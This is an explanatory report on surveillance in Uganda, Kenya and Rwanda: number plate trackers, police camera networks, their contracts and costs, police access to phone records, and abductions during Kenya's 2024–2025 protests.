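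Police may not be the only ones with access to the system. A police source told The Independent in 2025 that the Russian company still controlled key parts of it. The position data also travels over the networks of two telephone companies, one of them private. *MPs test out digital number plate tracking system* (Ochwo, 2026) reports that Sam Okiding, a general who represents the army in Parliament, said he was convinced that the data is stored in Uganda. Even if it is, people outside the country may still be able to log in.

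### Stolen vehicles, gunmen and the opposition

The government argues that ITMS helps police deal with thieves, dangerous drivers and the gunmen on motorcycles whose killings led to Museveni's 2018 security plan. It also expects the system to improve tax collection and stop people registering the same vehicle twice.

The best evidence for the trackable plates is on theft. Police told Parliament in September 2026 that they had recovered 337 of 375 stolen motor vehicles (90%) and 174 of 782 motorcycles reported stolen (22%). The Observer pointed out that nobody has shown how many of these recoveries came from trackers rather than cameras or ordinary detective work. A fair test would compare recovery rates for vehicles with and without a tracker.

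The gap between cars and motorcycles weakens the government's original argument, because the killers rode motorcycles. A tracker has an advantage over a camera because it keeps reporting when the rider covers the plate. But a gunman can remove the tracker, or steal a motorcycle so that the records lead police to its owner instead. If police can find only about a fifth of stolen motorcycles, they can't count on finding one that a careful assassin has used.

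Joel Ssenyonyi, the leader of the opposition in Parliament, says the plates are for "political surveillance" of Museveni's opponents. He cites the cameras around Bobi Wine's home and the footage police withheld after a supporter's death, but neither example involves the trackers. He also complains that the system has failed to find stolen cars. Both criticisms could be true, since police could neglect ordinary thefts and still make the effort to monitor a politician.

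The fear that police will use the trackers to follow opponents is reasonable, although no case has been documented. Police have said they used plate readers to look for protesters in 2020, and the October 2026 test showed that the command centre can find a particular MP's vehicle. Human Rights Watch wants the government to scrap the system.

### Parliament's inquiry of 2023

Two parliamentary committees published a joint report on the contract in May 2023. They criticised the government for choosing the company without competition and outside procurement law. They told the works ministry to follow the results of a pilot study, which had reportedly covered 20 vehicles, although they had not seen those results. They also found that the company had resolved the bankruptcy cases its creditors had brought in Moscow.

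The best-known finding is that the government failed to check the company properly. Human Rights Watch attributed this finding to members of the investigating committee. According to Odongo, nine MPs who disowned the majority's report wrote that there had been "no due diligence" (no proper investigation of the company's money and skills) and demanded that the government end the contract, but the majority approved the project.

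Other evidence supports the nine. Parliament of Uganda (2023) reports that a junior finance minister, Amos Lugoloobi, told MPs in August 2023 that his ministry had made no such checks because the contract had a security element. Officials did visit Moscow that year, well after the signing. Daily Monitor's sources said the officials saw ordinary plate-reading cameras there, not plates with trackers, and saw no sample of the new plates because a factory in Poland was making them.

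The Committee on Physical Infrastructure had opened a further inquiry by then. On 11 October 2023, after a complaint from the security minister and the attorney general, the deputy speaker, Thomas Tayebwa, moved the inquiry to a classified committee. That committee consists of the chairs of the budget and defence committees and one member chosen by the speaker, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Classified Committee takes over investigation into digital number plates* (2023). Tayebwa added the chair of the infrastructure committee. The members had 45 days to report privately to the speaker, who would take the matter up with the president. The government launched the plates three weeks into that period.

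When MPs wanted to investigate ITMS in public, Tayebwa relied on a section of the Public Finance Management Act about secret spending. Three years later, when auditors asked about the money, the president's office told them that the government had spent nothing on the project because the investor was paying for it. That answer is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier treatment of ITMS as secret spending.

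### What the law permits

Article 27 of Uganda's constitution protects the privacy of a person's home, correspondence, communications and other property. Legal Brain Trust, a non-profit, asked the Court of Appeal to halt ITMS, but the court refused in June 2023 because the group had not shown "irreparable damage", JURIST reported. The company had not yet supplied any plates, so such damage would have been hard to show.

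The Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 covers the location records, but it allows the government to collect personal data for national security, the government's stated reason for ITMS. In October 2026, CIPESA told Parliament that the government had never published an assessment of the system's effect on people's data (Wanyama, 2026, *CIPESA Submits Comments to Parliament on Uganda’s Digital Number Plate Project*). The group wants legal limits on what police may use the records for, judicial oversight, and disclosure of how long the government keeps the data.

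The Regulation of Interception of Communications Act of 2010 permits "lawful interception and monitoring" of communications as they pass through a telephone network. Human Rights Watch considers both laws too broad to meet international standards. The 2010 law is also poorly suited to trackers, because interception normally means listening in on messages between other people, and a tracker sends its messages to the police system. The government can therefore argue that it intercepts nothing and that rules on interception don't protect the driver.

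### The second inquiry, in 2026

Parliament took up the project again because of plate shortages. In July 2026 motor dealers demanded that the government cancel the contract, and the Committee on Physical Infrastructure held weeks of hearings that autumn. On 2 October committee members went to Naguru and gave police the registration numbers of their own vehicles. Mpaka said afterwards that the system could track both cars and motorcycles.

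Sam Mayanja, who told the committee he was speaking as attorney general, said the contract did not bind Uganda because nobody had met its basic conditions. A week earlier, the defence minister, Kiryowa Kiwanuka, had defended the legality of the payment terms, according to a Nile Post report on allAfrica. The company owns the software until the contract ends, so if Mayanja is right, it is unclear who controls the software and the records.

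MPs also asked why the project's cost had gone from $123 million to $257 million, according to another Nile Post report on allAfrica. The increase dates from 2023 or earlier, since the lower figure is the company's own feasibility estimate and the higher one was already in the financial model that Daily Monitor reviewed that year. The finance ministry said the company had invested $115 million by July 2026, but couldn't say how much of it the company had already recovered.

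The auditor general, Edward Akol, had never audited the project. According to the Parliament of Uganda, he told MPs that he had received the agreement only on 13 October 2026, more than five years after it was signed, and that the president's office still called ITMS a pilot. His office gave the committee preliminary findings within days.

Museveni met the committee at the end of October and warned its members not to produce an inaccurate report. He ordered talks between the company, officials and MPs. Kakande said the system worked well but needed some new software, and that the government was renegotiating its share of the revenue. At the start of November, the company was still fitting trackers while the committee prepared its findings.

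## Kenya: the Nairobi and Mombasa camera network

Kenya's police had a camera network by mid-2015, three years before Uganda signed its contract with Huawei. Huawei also supplied the equipment in Kenya, but the government's contract was with Safaricom, the country's biggest telephone company, which built the system before being paid. The plans included number plate recognition. The network has probably never recognised faces, because in June 2026 the interior minister said that Kenya still had no way to match a face on camera with official records.

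### The plan before Westgate

In September 2013, gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. Domino Theory, like most accounts, gives this and other terrorist attacks as the reason Kenya turned to Huawei and Safaricom.

The government hurried because of Westgate, but the police had wanted a digital radio network and cameras since 2006, according to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014). The police commissioner asked for the money in 2010 and didn't get it. In 2011 the Treasury asked China to pay, and China agreed on condition that the interior ministry hire a Chinese company. ZTE won the contract over Huawei, which appealed and lost. People then began to ask why the equipment cost so much. The ministry ended the process in October 2013, the month after Westgate,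 citing a lack of money. Five months later it declared that it urgently needed a police camera system.

### A contract without competition

Kenyan law let a ministry buy from a single chosen company if the need was urgent and other methods were impractical. The ministry also had to show that it could not have foreseen the urgency and had not caused it by its own delay. On 24 March 2014 the police asked to use this procedure. A special security committee agreed the next day, and the ministry invited Safaricom to bid that same day. Safaricom had the award by 8 May.

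MPs learned of the deal from the press. On 5 June the National Assembly's security committee told the ministry not to sign it. Business Daily reported that committee members objected to the lack of competition and doubted that Safaricom could build such a system. They also feared espionage through the company's foreign owners, the largest of which was the British operator Vodafone, with 40%.

Three weeks later the committee's chairman, Asman Kamama, told journalists that the inquiry had found "various irregularities", according to allAfrica's *MPs Team to Submit Safaricom Report Next Week* (2014). A television report suggested that somebody had compromised the committee. The committee's vice-chairman replied that members were "not for hire", according to The Standard. In July the committee declared the procurement "above board" and asked the Assembly to approve it. By then MPs had heard from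 the procurement regulator, which had reviewed the ministry's papers and found no breach of the law. The regulator's finding is enough to explain why the committee changed its mind, but it did not ease suspicion.

The committee's reasoning about urgency was poor. One of its examples of unforeseeable danger, the massacre at Mpeketoni, near the coast, happened in June 2014, after the award. The ministry had also been trying to buy the same thing for eight years, so it could hardly call the need unforeseen. The committee's better argument was that open tenders kept ending in court. Besides the dispute between ZTE and Huawei, Tetra Radio was still suing over a police radio licence it had won in 2002 and never paid for. But avoiding lawsuits did not meet the law's requirement of an emergency.

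Nation's *House amends report on Safaricom security deal* reported that the committee later withdrew its express clearance and instead asked the ministry to follow procurement law and all other relevant laws. This allowed the deal to proceed without MPs vouching for it. The Standard's *Safaricom finally inks Sh15 billion security deal with Kenyan Government* covered the signing, and Safaricom's *2014-2015 FY Press Commentary* dates the government's decision to entrust Safaricom with the network to December 2014. About seven months had passed since the award, which would have been enough time for a quick competitive tender.

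Two consultants had warned the committee that Kenya lacked the legal framework and the rules on handling evidence that it would need to use the recordings. They also called the loss of privacy "a necessary evil", and the minutes record this as something the committee had established. The committee's original report recommended approving the contract and quickly extending the system to the rest of the country, but made no recommendations on privacy or evidence.

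### The price and how Kenya paid it

Newspapers gave prices between 12 billion and 18.8 billion Kenyan shillings (KSh) for this contract. Safaricom's price was KSh 14.9 billion before tax, which HumanIPO converted at the time to $169 million. That price included KSh 12.7 billion for building the system and KSh 2.2 billion for five years of support. Adding 16% value added tax and 10% excise duty raised the total to KSh 18.8 billion, or about $213 million at the same exchange rate.

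The government planned to cover part of that by giving Safaricom radio frequencies for a commercial 4G network. The Treasury valued the frequencies at KSh 6.75 billion, which left KSh 12 billion to pay in cash over four years. Payments would begin a year after the system started working.

Safaricom told MPs that it would do the work at cost, open its books and refund any overcharge. The minutes of the same meeting mention 11.5% interest on the delayed payments. The Treasury's schedule of KSh 3 billion a year for four years covers the KSh 12 billion owed but no interest. At 11.5%, the yearly payment would have been about KSh 3.9 billion. The committee's findings do not explain the difference.

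MPs also worried that an annual fee of KSh 444 million to use Safaricom's masts and other sites was a hidden cost. It was probably already part of the price, since it comes to KSh 2.2 billion over five years, the same as the support charge.

The government paid late and, it seems, on different terms. Safaricom received the first payment, KSh 7.5 billion, on 24 November 2016, 18 months after the system went live, according to Business Daily's *Safaricom gets Sh7.5 billion payout for security network job*. The remaining KSh 7.4 billion was due in quarterly instalments of KSh 939 million, which would have taken until about September 2018. The two sums equal the full price before tax, with no deduction for the radio frequencies, so the government had apparently dropped that exchange or settled it separately. Safaricom's chief executive, Bob Collymore, said the tax treatment of some of the money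 was still an issue.

Kenya's main network does not fit the pattern of tied Chinese loans that IDS researchers described to Semafor. Kenya tried such a loan in 2012, but it failed. Safaricom brought in Huawei as a subcontractor, and told MPs that no other equipment supplier could deliver within four months. Coda Story gives a simpler explanation of the purchase, that Kenya had a problem and Huawei had cameras to sell.

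### What Safaricom and Huawei built

Much of what Kenya bought was communications equipment. The police were using a radio system about 30 years old, which Safaricom was to replace with a police-only 4G network. The new network would share masts with Safaricom's commercial network but run separately. The list Safaricom gave MPs had 80 base stations, 6,000 handheld devices, 1,000 desktop devices and 600 sets for vehicles, with internet connections for 195 police stations.

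The list also included 1,800 high-definition cameras, 1,500 for Nairobi and 300 for Mombasa. Accounts that rely on Huawei often place them all in Nairobi. The Africa-China Reporting Project, for instance, puts more than 1,800 cameras in central Nairobi alone. Domino Theory counts 1,800 cameras plus 200 traffic surveillance systems, so accounts that give Kenya 2,000 cameras have probably added the two together. Domino Theory also counts 116 base stations, nearly 50% more than Safaricom had planned.

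The cameras send live pictures to the Integrated Command, Control and Communication Centre (IC3) at police headquarters in Nairobi. The consultants told MPs that software there would show operators where police vehicles were, so they could send the nearest patrol to an incident. Officers would be able to send photographs from the scene with handheld devices, and "smart" cameras would read number plates. Safaricom planned two operations centres in Nairobi and one in Mombasa.

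The first phase went live in May 2015. Safaricom said it had trained more than 10,000 officers to use and maintain the system. Safaricom had promised MPs that neither it nor its agents would have access once the police took over. But Domino Theory describes Huawei's job as building and maintaining the equipment, and engineers can't usually maintain a network without some access to it. The promise would be more credible if the government published the maintenance terms.

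The ministry told MPs in 2014 that Nakuru and Eldoret would come next. Safaricom estimated that covering the remaining 45 of Kenya's 47 counties would cost about KSh 21 billion more. The government's June 2026 plan also listed Nakuru and Eldoret among the towns due to get cameras, which suggests that the extension never happened or was only small in scale.

### What the figure of $219 million may include

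Wakabi, who co-edited the IDS report, put Kenya's spending at $219 million in his interview with CIVICUS. He didn't break the figure down, but the known contracts narrow down what it could cover.

| Contract | Approximate value | Could it be in the $219 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom network, before tax | $169 million | Yes, leaving $50 million for something else |
| Safaricom network, with tax | $213 million | Yes, and it would account for nearly all of it |
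| Huawei's work at Konza | $172.5 million | Not in full alongside the Safaricom network |
| The larger agreement with China that covered Konza | $665.4 million | No |
| Face recognition plan of June 2026 | about $190 million | No, because the government announced it after the IDS report came out |

The $219 million figure is most likely the price of the Safaricom contract with tax. That price, KSh 18.8 billion, equals $219 million at about 86 shillings to the dollar, close to the rate of about 88 that HumanIPO had used. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a different set of contracts could add up to the same total.

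Konza Technopolis is a technology city that the government is building south-east of Nairobi. Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*, gives the two Konza figures in the table and describes plans for public safety and traffic systems there. Jili was a scholar at EPIC, an American privacy organisation. If the IDS researchers used the pre-tax price of the Safaricom contract, the surveillance part of Konza could account for the remaining $50 million. Huawei's entire work at Konza is too large to do so, since it and the Safaricom contract add up to more than $340 million.

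The 200 traffic systems that Huawei supplied were part of the police network, so the Safaricom contract covers their cost. According to the institute's release on IPS, the researchers were counting what governments pay Chinese companies, so a traffic system that a country other than China financed and supplied does not belong in the total.

The same definition raises a problem if the $219 million does come from the Safaricom contract. Kenya paid that money to a Kenyan company, and only some of it went on to Huawei. About KSh 3.9 billion was tax, which would return to the government. Much of the rest paid for police radios and internet connections. The sum is a fair estimate of what the whole policing network cost Kenya, but it overstates spending on Chinese surveillance cameras.

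### Whether the cameras recognise faces

Face recognition does not appear on Safaricom's 2014 equipment list. When the finance minister appeared before the committee that July, members noted that nobody had arranged to connect the system to the registration bureau, which keeps Kenyans' identity records. Kamama recommended linking the system to a national biometric database.

By 2022, outsiders were describing the network as though the police had added face recognition. According to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*, the cameras rely on biometric data that the public cannot audit. If the police did add it, they probably did so between the network's launch in 2015 and 2022.

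The interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, said in a television interview in June 2026 that investigators often looked through footage by eye, then showed the suspect's picture to the public in the hope that somebody would know the face. Kenya had no central system for matching footage with identity records. It also lacked a face recognition database for comparing camera images with the government's photographs, according to Kamau (2026), in *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First*.

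This statement from Murkomen, the minister responsible for the police, is the best evidence available. The admission was embarrassing 11 years after the network opened, but he was promoting a replacement, so he had a reason to make the old system sound worse than it was. His statement also does not rule out a small watchlist, because the police could load a few thousand photographs of wanted people without using the national register. But a force with a good face recognition system would have less need to ask the public to identify people. No known police statement or court case shows one of these cameras identifying a particular person by face.

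Kenya may have gained one of the missing parts in July 2026, when Murkomen was due to launch a new biometric identification system at the headquarters of the Directorate of Criminal Investigations, according to allAfrica's *Murkomen to Launch Multi-Biometric Identification System At DCI Headquarters* (2026). Police forces use such systems to search stored fingerprints and sometimes faces. The announcement described it as a forensic tool and did not connect it with street cameras.

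### The new plan of 2026

Murkomen wants to connect the two. On 14 June 2026 he announced cameras for Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu, Nakuru, Eldoret and Nyeri, citing pickpocketing, theft and gangs of children in central Nairobi, according to *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026). Ten days later, on the eve of a protest anniversary, he gave a different reason, saying the project would identify hired "goons" who joined demonstrations to loot and destroy property, according to *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (Capital FM, 2026).

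The new reason matters more for ordinary protesters because, under the plan, police would compare camera images with the photographs in national identification records and eventually confirm identities on the spot. They could identify peaceful marchers as easily as looters. Murkomen promised to protect privacy and said the cameras would be only in public places, not in homes or hotels, but this limit gives protesters little protection because demonstrations take place in public.

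He put the cost at KSh 22 billion to 25 billion. The upper figure is about two-thirds more in shillings than the first network cost before tax. The money might come in phases and partly from private companies, which could mean another arrangement like Safaricom's. The upgraded IC3 would run the system.

Early reports gave different timetables. Capital FM reported that the purchase was in its final stages and that the system would be working within three to six months. Two days later Kamau reported that the government aimed to finish the purchase within two months, and that Nairobi would get the technology within six months of the purchase beginning. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced a contractor, and the six-month limit reported by Capital FM is only weeks away.

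In his reported remarks, Murkomen did not say how many of the original 1,800 cameras still work. Safaricom's five-year support deal ran out around 2020 unless the government renewed it. Ngugi warns that cities that neglect maintenance, power supplies and trained operators often end up with expensive equipment and little usable footage. IC3's need for an upgrade suggests that the first system has aged, although the new software would probably require one anyway.

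Nairobi's governor, Johnson Sakaja, also announced AI-linked cameras for the whole city in July 2026, according to Kamau (2026), in *Nairobi To Get Citywide CCTV, New Police Unit*. They would accompany a new Nairobi Metropolitan Police Unit, for which the city and the national police would train 2,500 officers. The unit would have its own command centre at Kamukunji police station, according to Odeny (2026), in *Sakaja reveals plan for Nairobi Metropolitan Police Unit*. allAfrica's *Nairobi Metropolitan Police Unit to Adopt NYPD-Style Tech and Data Policing Model* (2026) reported that Murkomen had already said technology and data would be the backbone of the unit's work. Sakaja's cameras may be the Nairobi part of Murkomen's project. If they are a separate network, the city will have two command centres, and the government will have to decide which of them can search the national identity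 photographs.

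## Kenya: surveillance during the 2024 and 2025 protests

In November 2024, Kenyan investigators got a student's phone records from Safaricom without a court order, in a case over a post about President William Ruto. This came out in open court, which makes it the best-documented case of surveillance from the protest period. Nobody has documented a similar case involving the cameras Safaricom built for the police.

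### Protests, deaths and abductions

The protests began in June 2024 against a finance bill that would have raised taxes on food, transport and other essentials. Young Kenyans organised them largely on TikTok and X, without formal leaders, and the protests spread to 44 of the country's 47 counties. On 25 June, after MPs passed the bill, protesters entered parliament and police fired live rounds. Thousands marched again in June 2025, angry that nobody had been held accountable for the previous year's killings and that Albert Ojwang, a 31-year-old teacher and blogger, had just died in police custody. At least 16 people died in the anniversary protests, mostly from gunshot wounds.

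Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) estimates that the security forces' response led to 128 killings, 83 enforced disappearances and at least 3,000 arbitrary arrests from June 2024 onwards. In an enforced disappearance, state agents or people working for them seize someone and hide where they are holding the person. Kenyans usually call this an abduction.

Counts of abductions in 2024 agree closely. The Law Society of Kenya had recorded 72 by the end of August, including people already released. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, counted 82 between June and December. Amnesty gives 83 for 2024, but it also gives 83 for the whole period up to late 2025. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes further abductions in 2025, so 83 is probably too low for the two years together.

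### What coverage of the IDS report claims

According to the CMS summary of the IDS report, surveillance was used to monitor Kenyan activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests, and several of them were later abducted. The summary doesn't name the activists or the tools used to monitor them. Because the IDS report is about street cameras, readers will naturally assume that cameras were used.

Other accounts of the report do not support that reading. The institute's release on IPS and Wakabi's CIVICUS interview both mention Kenya only for its spending. In the interview, Wakabi named Uganda and Zimbabwe as the countries that use face recognition to suppress dissent.

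It is plausible that the security agencies watched activists, and there is good evidence that they read activists' posts. It is harder to show that surveillance led to an abduction, because that requires knowing how the captors found the person they abducted.

### How police get phone records

Kenyan police need a court order to get a phone company's records of someone's calls and location. In October 2024, Nation's *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects* cited police officers and employees of the phone company Safaricom who said police could readily get the records without an order. Requests go through a team of police officers attached to Safaricom's headquarters, under a senior Safaricom manager.

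Much of the process is automatic. In 2012, Safaricom asked a British company, Neural Technologies, to give police access to the call data that its fraud detection system already stored. Searches became almost instant. Safaricom insiders told the reporters that the system had too few safeguards to stop staff from approving requests without scrutiny.

To catch someone, officers use the masts to work out roughly where the phone is, then drive there with a sensor that detects its signal. A paramilitary officer said the sensor could bring them within about 10 metres, and they then got out and cordoned off the area.

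By 2018, Neural Technologies also had a prototype that one of its directors jokingly called "Find my Friends". It mapped a target's movements and looked for other phones that moved the same way. This might reveal a gang, but at a march it would pick out thousands of strangers walking down the same street. The company demonstrated the prototype to the reporters using Safaricom's database. The reporters did not establish that police ever used it.

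The investigation raised the possibility that phone data had helped with the abductions after June 2024, but the cases it documented were older. Trevor Ndwiga, who was on bail on terrorism charges, disappeared in September 2021. Safaricom certified two sets of records for his phone covering the same period, one placing him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi, so at least one was wrong. The police officers at Safaricom's headquarters handle these records even when their colleagues are the suspects, so the same problem would arise in any inquiry into the protest abductions.

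Safaricom denied breaching its customers' privacy and said it released call records only to verified law enforcement authorities and only when a court order required it. Amnesty International reported that Safaricom then withdrew its advertising from Nation's owner and threatened legal action. Safaricom's lawyers called the withdrawal a lawful commercial decision.

A year later, the lawyers described the rules more loosely, telling Amnesty that access required "appropriate legal instruments" or "other clearly defined circumstances permitted by law", which could cover much more than a court order. They also said that Safaricom had not designed its systems to track anyone's live location. That may be literally true, but call records show where a phone was during each call, so police can look up its location a minute after one call and search again after the next.

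### The trial of David Mokaya

On 14 November 2024, two Kenyan rights groups wrote to Safaricom about Nation's findings. They objected in particular to police officers handling records that might implicate other officers, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Lobby groups accuse Safaricom of data breach, call for accountability*.

On the same day, the Directorate of Criminal Investigations (DCI) asked Safaricom for the call records of four numbers linked to David Mokaya, a finance student at Moi University. Prosecutors accused him of sharing an image of a funeral procession that they said referred to Ruto. Safaricom gave the DCI a report covering 15 October to 13 November without a court order, according to News Trends' *Safaricom Admits to Releasing Student's Data Without Court Order, Court Hears*. Safaricom had issued its denial to Nation about two weeks earlier.

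Accounts differ over who admitted this in court. News Trends names Daniel Khamisi of Safaricom's security department, while Amnesty describes a police officer stationed at Safaricom. They may be two witnesses, or one man whose job reporters understood differently. According to Amnesty, the witness said that officers had also traced Mokaya's phone by triangulation, estimating its position from several masts, and that he had not known the law required a court order. If an officer whose job is to handle such requests didn't know that, Mokaya's case was probably not an exception.

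The magistrate acquitted Mokaya in February 2026 because no direct evidence linked him to the alleged offence. She also said police had failed in their duty by getting evidence from Safaricom without court orders, according to Nation's *Ruto false information case collapses, David Mokaya acquitted*. Citizen Digital's *Student charged for sharing image of 'Ruto's funeral procession' acquitted* reported that investigators claimed to have had orders to search his devices but never produced them.

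Sworn testimony and a judgment document Mokaya's case. It shows that police unlawfully got phone records during this period to pursue a critic. But Mokaya went through a public trial over a post and nobody abducted him, so the case doesn't show that police used such records to abduct protesters.

### Which tools the other cases involve

Amnesty's researchers worked from December 2024 to October 2025. They spoke to 31 activists aged 18 to 28, all of whom had joined the 2024 protests, and seven older activists. They held interviews and focus groups in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu, and did other interviews online. They also interviewed journalists, rights groups and a man who runs paid pro-government campaigns on X. The interviews are good evidence of what happened to these activists and what they fear, but they can't show what share of protesters the state tracked.

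| Person | What happened | Tool alleged or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Muturi, son of the then attorney general | Hooded gunmen seized him in central Nairobi in June 2024 | None |
| Joshua Okayo, student leader | Captors seized him outside his home in June 2024 and held him for two days | None |
| Aslam and Jamil Longton, brothers | Disappeared for about a month from August 2024 | A local official knew of Aslam's protests |
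| Bernard Kavuli, student | Captors held him for more than two weeks from December 2024 | His posts on X; possibly phone location |
| "Mariam", Mombasa activist | Police held her in secret for two nights | Someone knew details of her child's school, possibly from an informer |
| Two filmmakers | Police detained them in May 2025 | Spyware |
| Albert Ojwang, blogger | Police arrested him over a post in June 2025 and he died in custody | Social media; how police linked him to the post is unclear |

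It is reasonable to suspect that Kavuli's captors used his phone to locate him. He received suspicious calls on the day of his abduction, and Amnesty suggests that his captors may have made them to generate location data. This would work, because a call creates a new record of the mast nearest the phone. But people also get odd calls for other reasons, and nobody has produced Safaricom's records for his number. Two other activists told Amnesty about redirected calls and network faults, which are even weaker evidence of location tracking.

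The evidence on social media is better, although much of it involves no special technology. Kavuli's captors repeatedly questioned him about his posts on X. Many of the people abducted had large followings and criticised the government publicly, so an officer with an ordinary account could have picked them out. Mary Wachuka Maina, a software developer, says that men close to Ruto hired her in late 2023 to build a system to monitor critics and journalists. The men deny this, and by her own account the deal collapsed.

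The spyware case has the strongest technical evidence. Citizen Lab, a research group that examines phones for spyware, found FlexiSpy on the filmmakers' phones and concluded that someone had installed it while the two men were in police custody. Police therefore couldn't have used it to find the men, but they could have used it to see whom the men contacted after their release.

Several activists told Amnesty that officers or captors also used threats or violence to make them unlock their phones. *Tech-facilitated violence increased during Gen Z protests* (Etyang, 2025) reports claims that captors showed some people screenshots of their private calls. Forced unlocking may explain this, because a screenshot is more likely to come from somebody's phone, possibly a friend's, than from a phone company's database.

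Informers and local knowledge left fewer traces but may have mattered a lot. Before the Longton brothers disappeared, a local security official told Jamil to stop his brother protesting or "they might harm him". An official who knows where a family lives can find them without tracking a phone. The person who threatened Mariam knew her child's name, age and class and the number plate of the school bus, most of which anyone could have learned by watching the school gate.

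### How much of the evidence involves cameras

None of these cases involves the camera network. Amnesty mentions the cameras only as background and names nobody whom a camera identified. It says face recognition cameras densely cover central Nairobi, where the city's main protests take place, and it wants the government to stop using them. Its source for the face recognition claim is a 2024 article in The Conversation, but the network has probably never had face recognition.

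Cameras would also have been a poor way to find most of the people reported abducted. Most were already prominent, with their names and faces on TikTok and X, so the captors needed to know where they were. A phone can be tracked throughout the day anywhere with coverage, while the cameras cover only parts of two cities. Face recognition would be more useful for identifying ordinary marchers.

The cameras could still have helped police during the protests without identifying anyone, because a commander watching a march live at the command centre could send officers to block a street. Police probably used them this way, though no record of it has come out.

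Police use of cameras is also harder to expose than their use of phone records. To get the phone records, police had to ask a company, which kept a record of the request and had an employee Mokaya's lawyer could question. The police run the cameras themselves and can search the footage without asking anyone outside the force. They may therefore have used cameras in cases that have not become public, but the known cases still suggest that they relied on phones and social media.

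Activists' fears are also mostly about phones. Some protesters avoided Safaricom, and others switched to keypad phones. Amnesty warns that switching can make protesters less safe, because keypad phones can't send encrypted messages. Keypad phones also connect to the same masts as smartphones, so they don't hide their owners' location. The fear had a chilling effect on speech too, as all the young activists said they had changed what they posted online.

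### The government's response

The government denied for months that it was behind the abductions. In his New Year's address for 2025, Ruto acknowledged "excessive and extrajudicial actions" by security officers. In May he said that everyone who had disappeared was back home and that he had ordered that it never happen again. In June, police arrested Ojwang and drove him 350 km to Nairobi, where he died. Police first said he had killed himself, but pathologists found injuries that ruled out suicide.

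The most damaging account came from Justin Muturi, a cabinet minister who had been attorney general when gunmen seized his son Leslie. In January 2025 he said publicly that a friend in the National Intelligence Service had told him the service was holding Leslie. He said he went to see Ruto, who phoned the head of the service and ordered Leslie's release, and that Leslie was free an hour later. Muturi lost his job in March. If his account is accurate, the intelligence service held at least one person in secret, and the president had the power to have him released.

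In their replies to Amnesty, officials said little about surveillance and didn't explain how the security agencies found the people they took. The interior minister's office said that officers who broke the law were individually responsible and would be investigated. The intelligence service said it was aware of the allegations. The police spokesperson didn't answer Nation's detailed questions about phone records.

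### Privacy law and the courts

Article 31 of Kenya's 2010 constitution protects privacy, including the privacy of communications. The state may restrict that right only under narrow conditions, and Kenyan courts have treated unlawful surveillance as a violation of it, according to ICNL, a group that studies the law on civil society.

The Data Protection Act of 2019 adds rules on how companies and public bodies handle personal data, including images of faces, but section 51 exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". Exempt processing must still follow the Act's principles on lawful processing and on collecting as little data as possible. But "public interest" is broad enough to cover almost any police operation, and police make the first judgement about what is necessary, which a person can't ask a court to review if they never learn of the search.

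The data protection commissioner, who enforces the Act, had not acted on the complaints about Safaricom when Amnesty published its findings. The commissioner's office told Amnesty only that it was committed to the constitution and supported the right to privacy. The commissioner is not known to have made any decision on the police cameras. According to CMS, none of the 11 governments in the IDS report assessed the human rights risks before installing its system.

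According to EPIC, a Kenyan court halted Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme, and ordered the government to assess the scheme's effect on people's data. The government appealed. The argument for requiring an assessment would also apply strongly to the June 2026 plan to match camera images with national identity photographs.

Judges have also ruled against the police in individual cases. In December 2024, a court refused prosecutors' request to detain 14 people for two weeks and search their phones and social media accounts. The 14 had been arrested at a protest against the abductions. But winning in court doesn't always help the victims. When the families of the Longton brothers and another activist, Bob Njagi, went to court in August 2024 to make police produce the three men, police ignored the case. The court found the police chief in contempt, and the authorities responded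 by withdrawing the judge's bodyguards, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025).

Mokaya has sued over his data. Soon after his acquittal, a High Court judge temporarily barred the DCI from sharing or transferring it, according to Citizen Digital's *Court bars DCI from transferring personal data of student acquitted*. In March 2026, the court extended the ban until it decides the case. Mokaya is seeking 200 million shillings (about $1.5 million) in compensation, Capital FM (2026) reported. If the High Court lets the DCI keep the data, police could keep unlawfully obtained records for later investigations, even when the original case fails.

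## Rwanda: cameras in Kigali and the monitoring of critics

Rwandan police have watched the main roads of Kigali, the capital, through a camera network since about 2019. Officials say they use it against speeding and street crime. As in Kenya, the best-documented complaints about how the state monitors its critics involve phones, and many of those critics live abroad.

### The plan for 349 cameras

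The camera plan became public in the first half of 2018. The Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), which runs government technology projects, asked for 5 billion Rwandan francs (then about $5.8 million) in the 2018/19 budget. According to The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, this would pay for 349 cameras at roughly 90 to 115 sites, with three or four at each. The sites included main road junctions and the Kigali Special Economic Zone, a business area in the suburbs.

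The price works out at nearly $17,000 per camera, but that also covered poles, towers, power supplies and fibre-optic cable. The order was small compared with the usual 2,000 to 5,000 cameras.

RISA's chief innovation officer, Antoine Sebera, said the cameras would deter criminals and make investigations easier. He also said the government wanted to protect the growing number of high-profile people coming to Kigali on business. Kampala got its first police cameras for a similar reason, the 2007 Commonwealth summit. Kigali hosted the summit in 2022.

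Rwanda Today's *Should public worry about privacy of data?* reported on 8 January 2020 that the government had put cameras along Kigali's main roads "earlier this year". That probably means 2019, since the article appeared only a week into 2020. A 2019 installation would fit a purchase from the 2018/19 budget, although the budget request doesn't prove that RISA spent the money. The head of the police, Dan Munyuza, said a presidential directive required camera networks across the country.

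The network has probably grown since, so 349 is a poor estimate of its present size. According to Tech Digest, the IDS researchers counted a total of 35,542 cameras across all the countries they studied except Zimbabwe, so they must have had some figure for Rwanda. It isn't clear whether Rwanda is one of the two countries for which they found no spending figure. The 2018 request would have given them a planned cost, but not an actual one.

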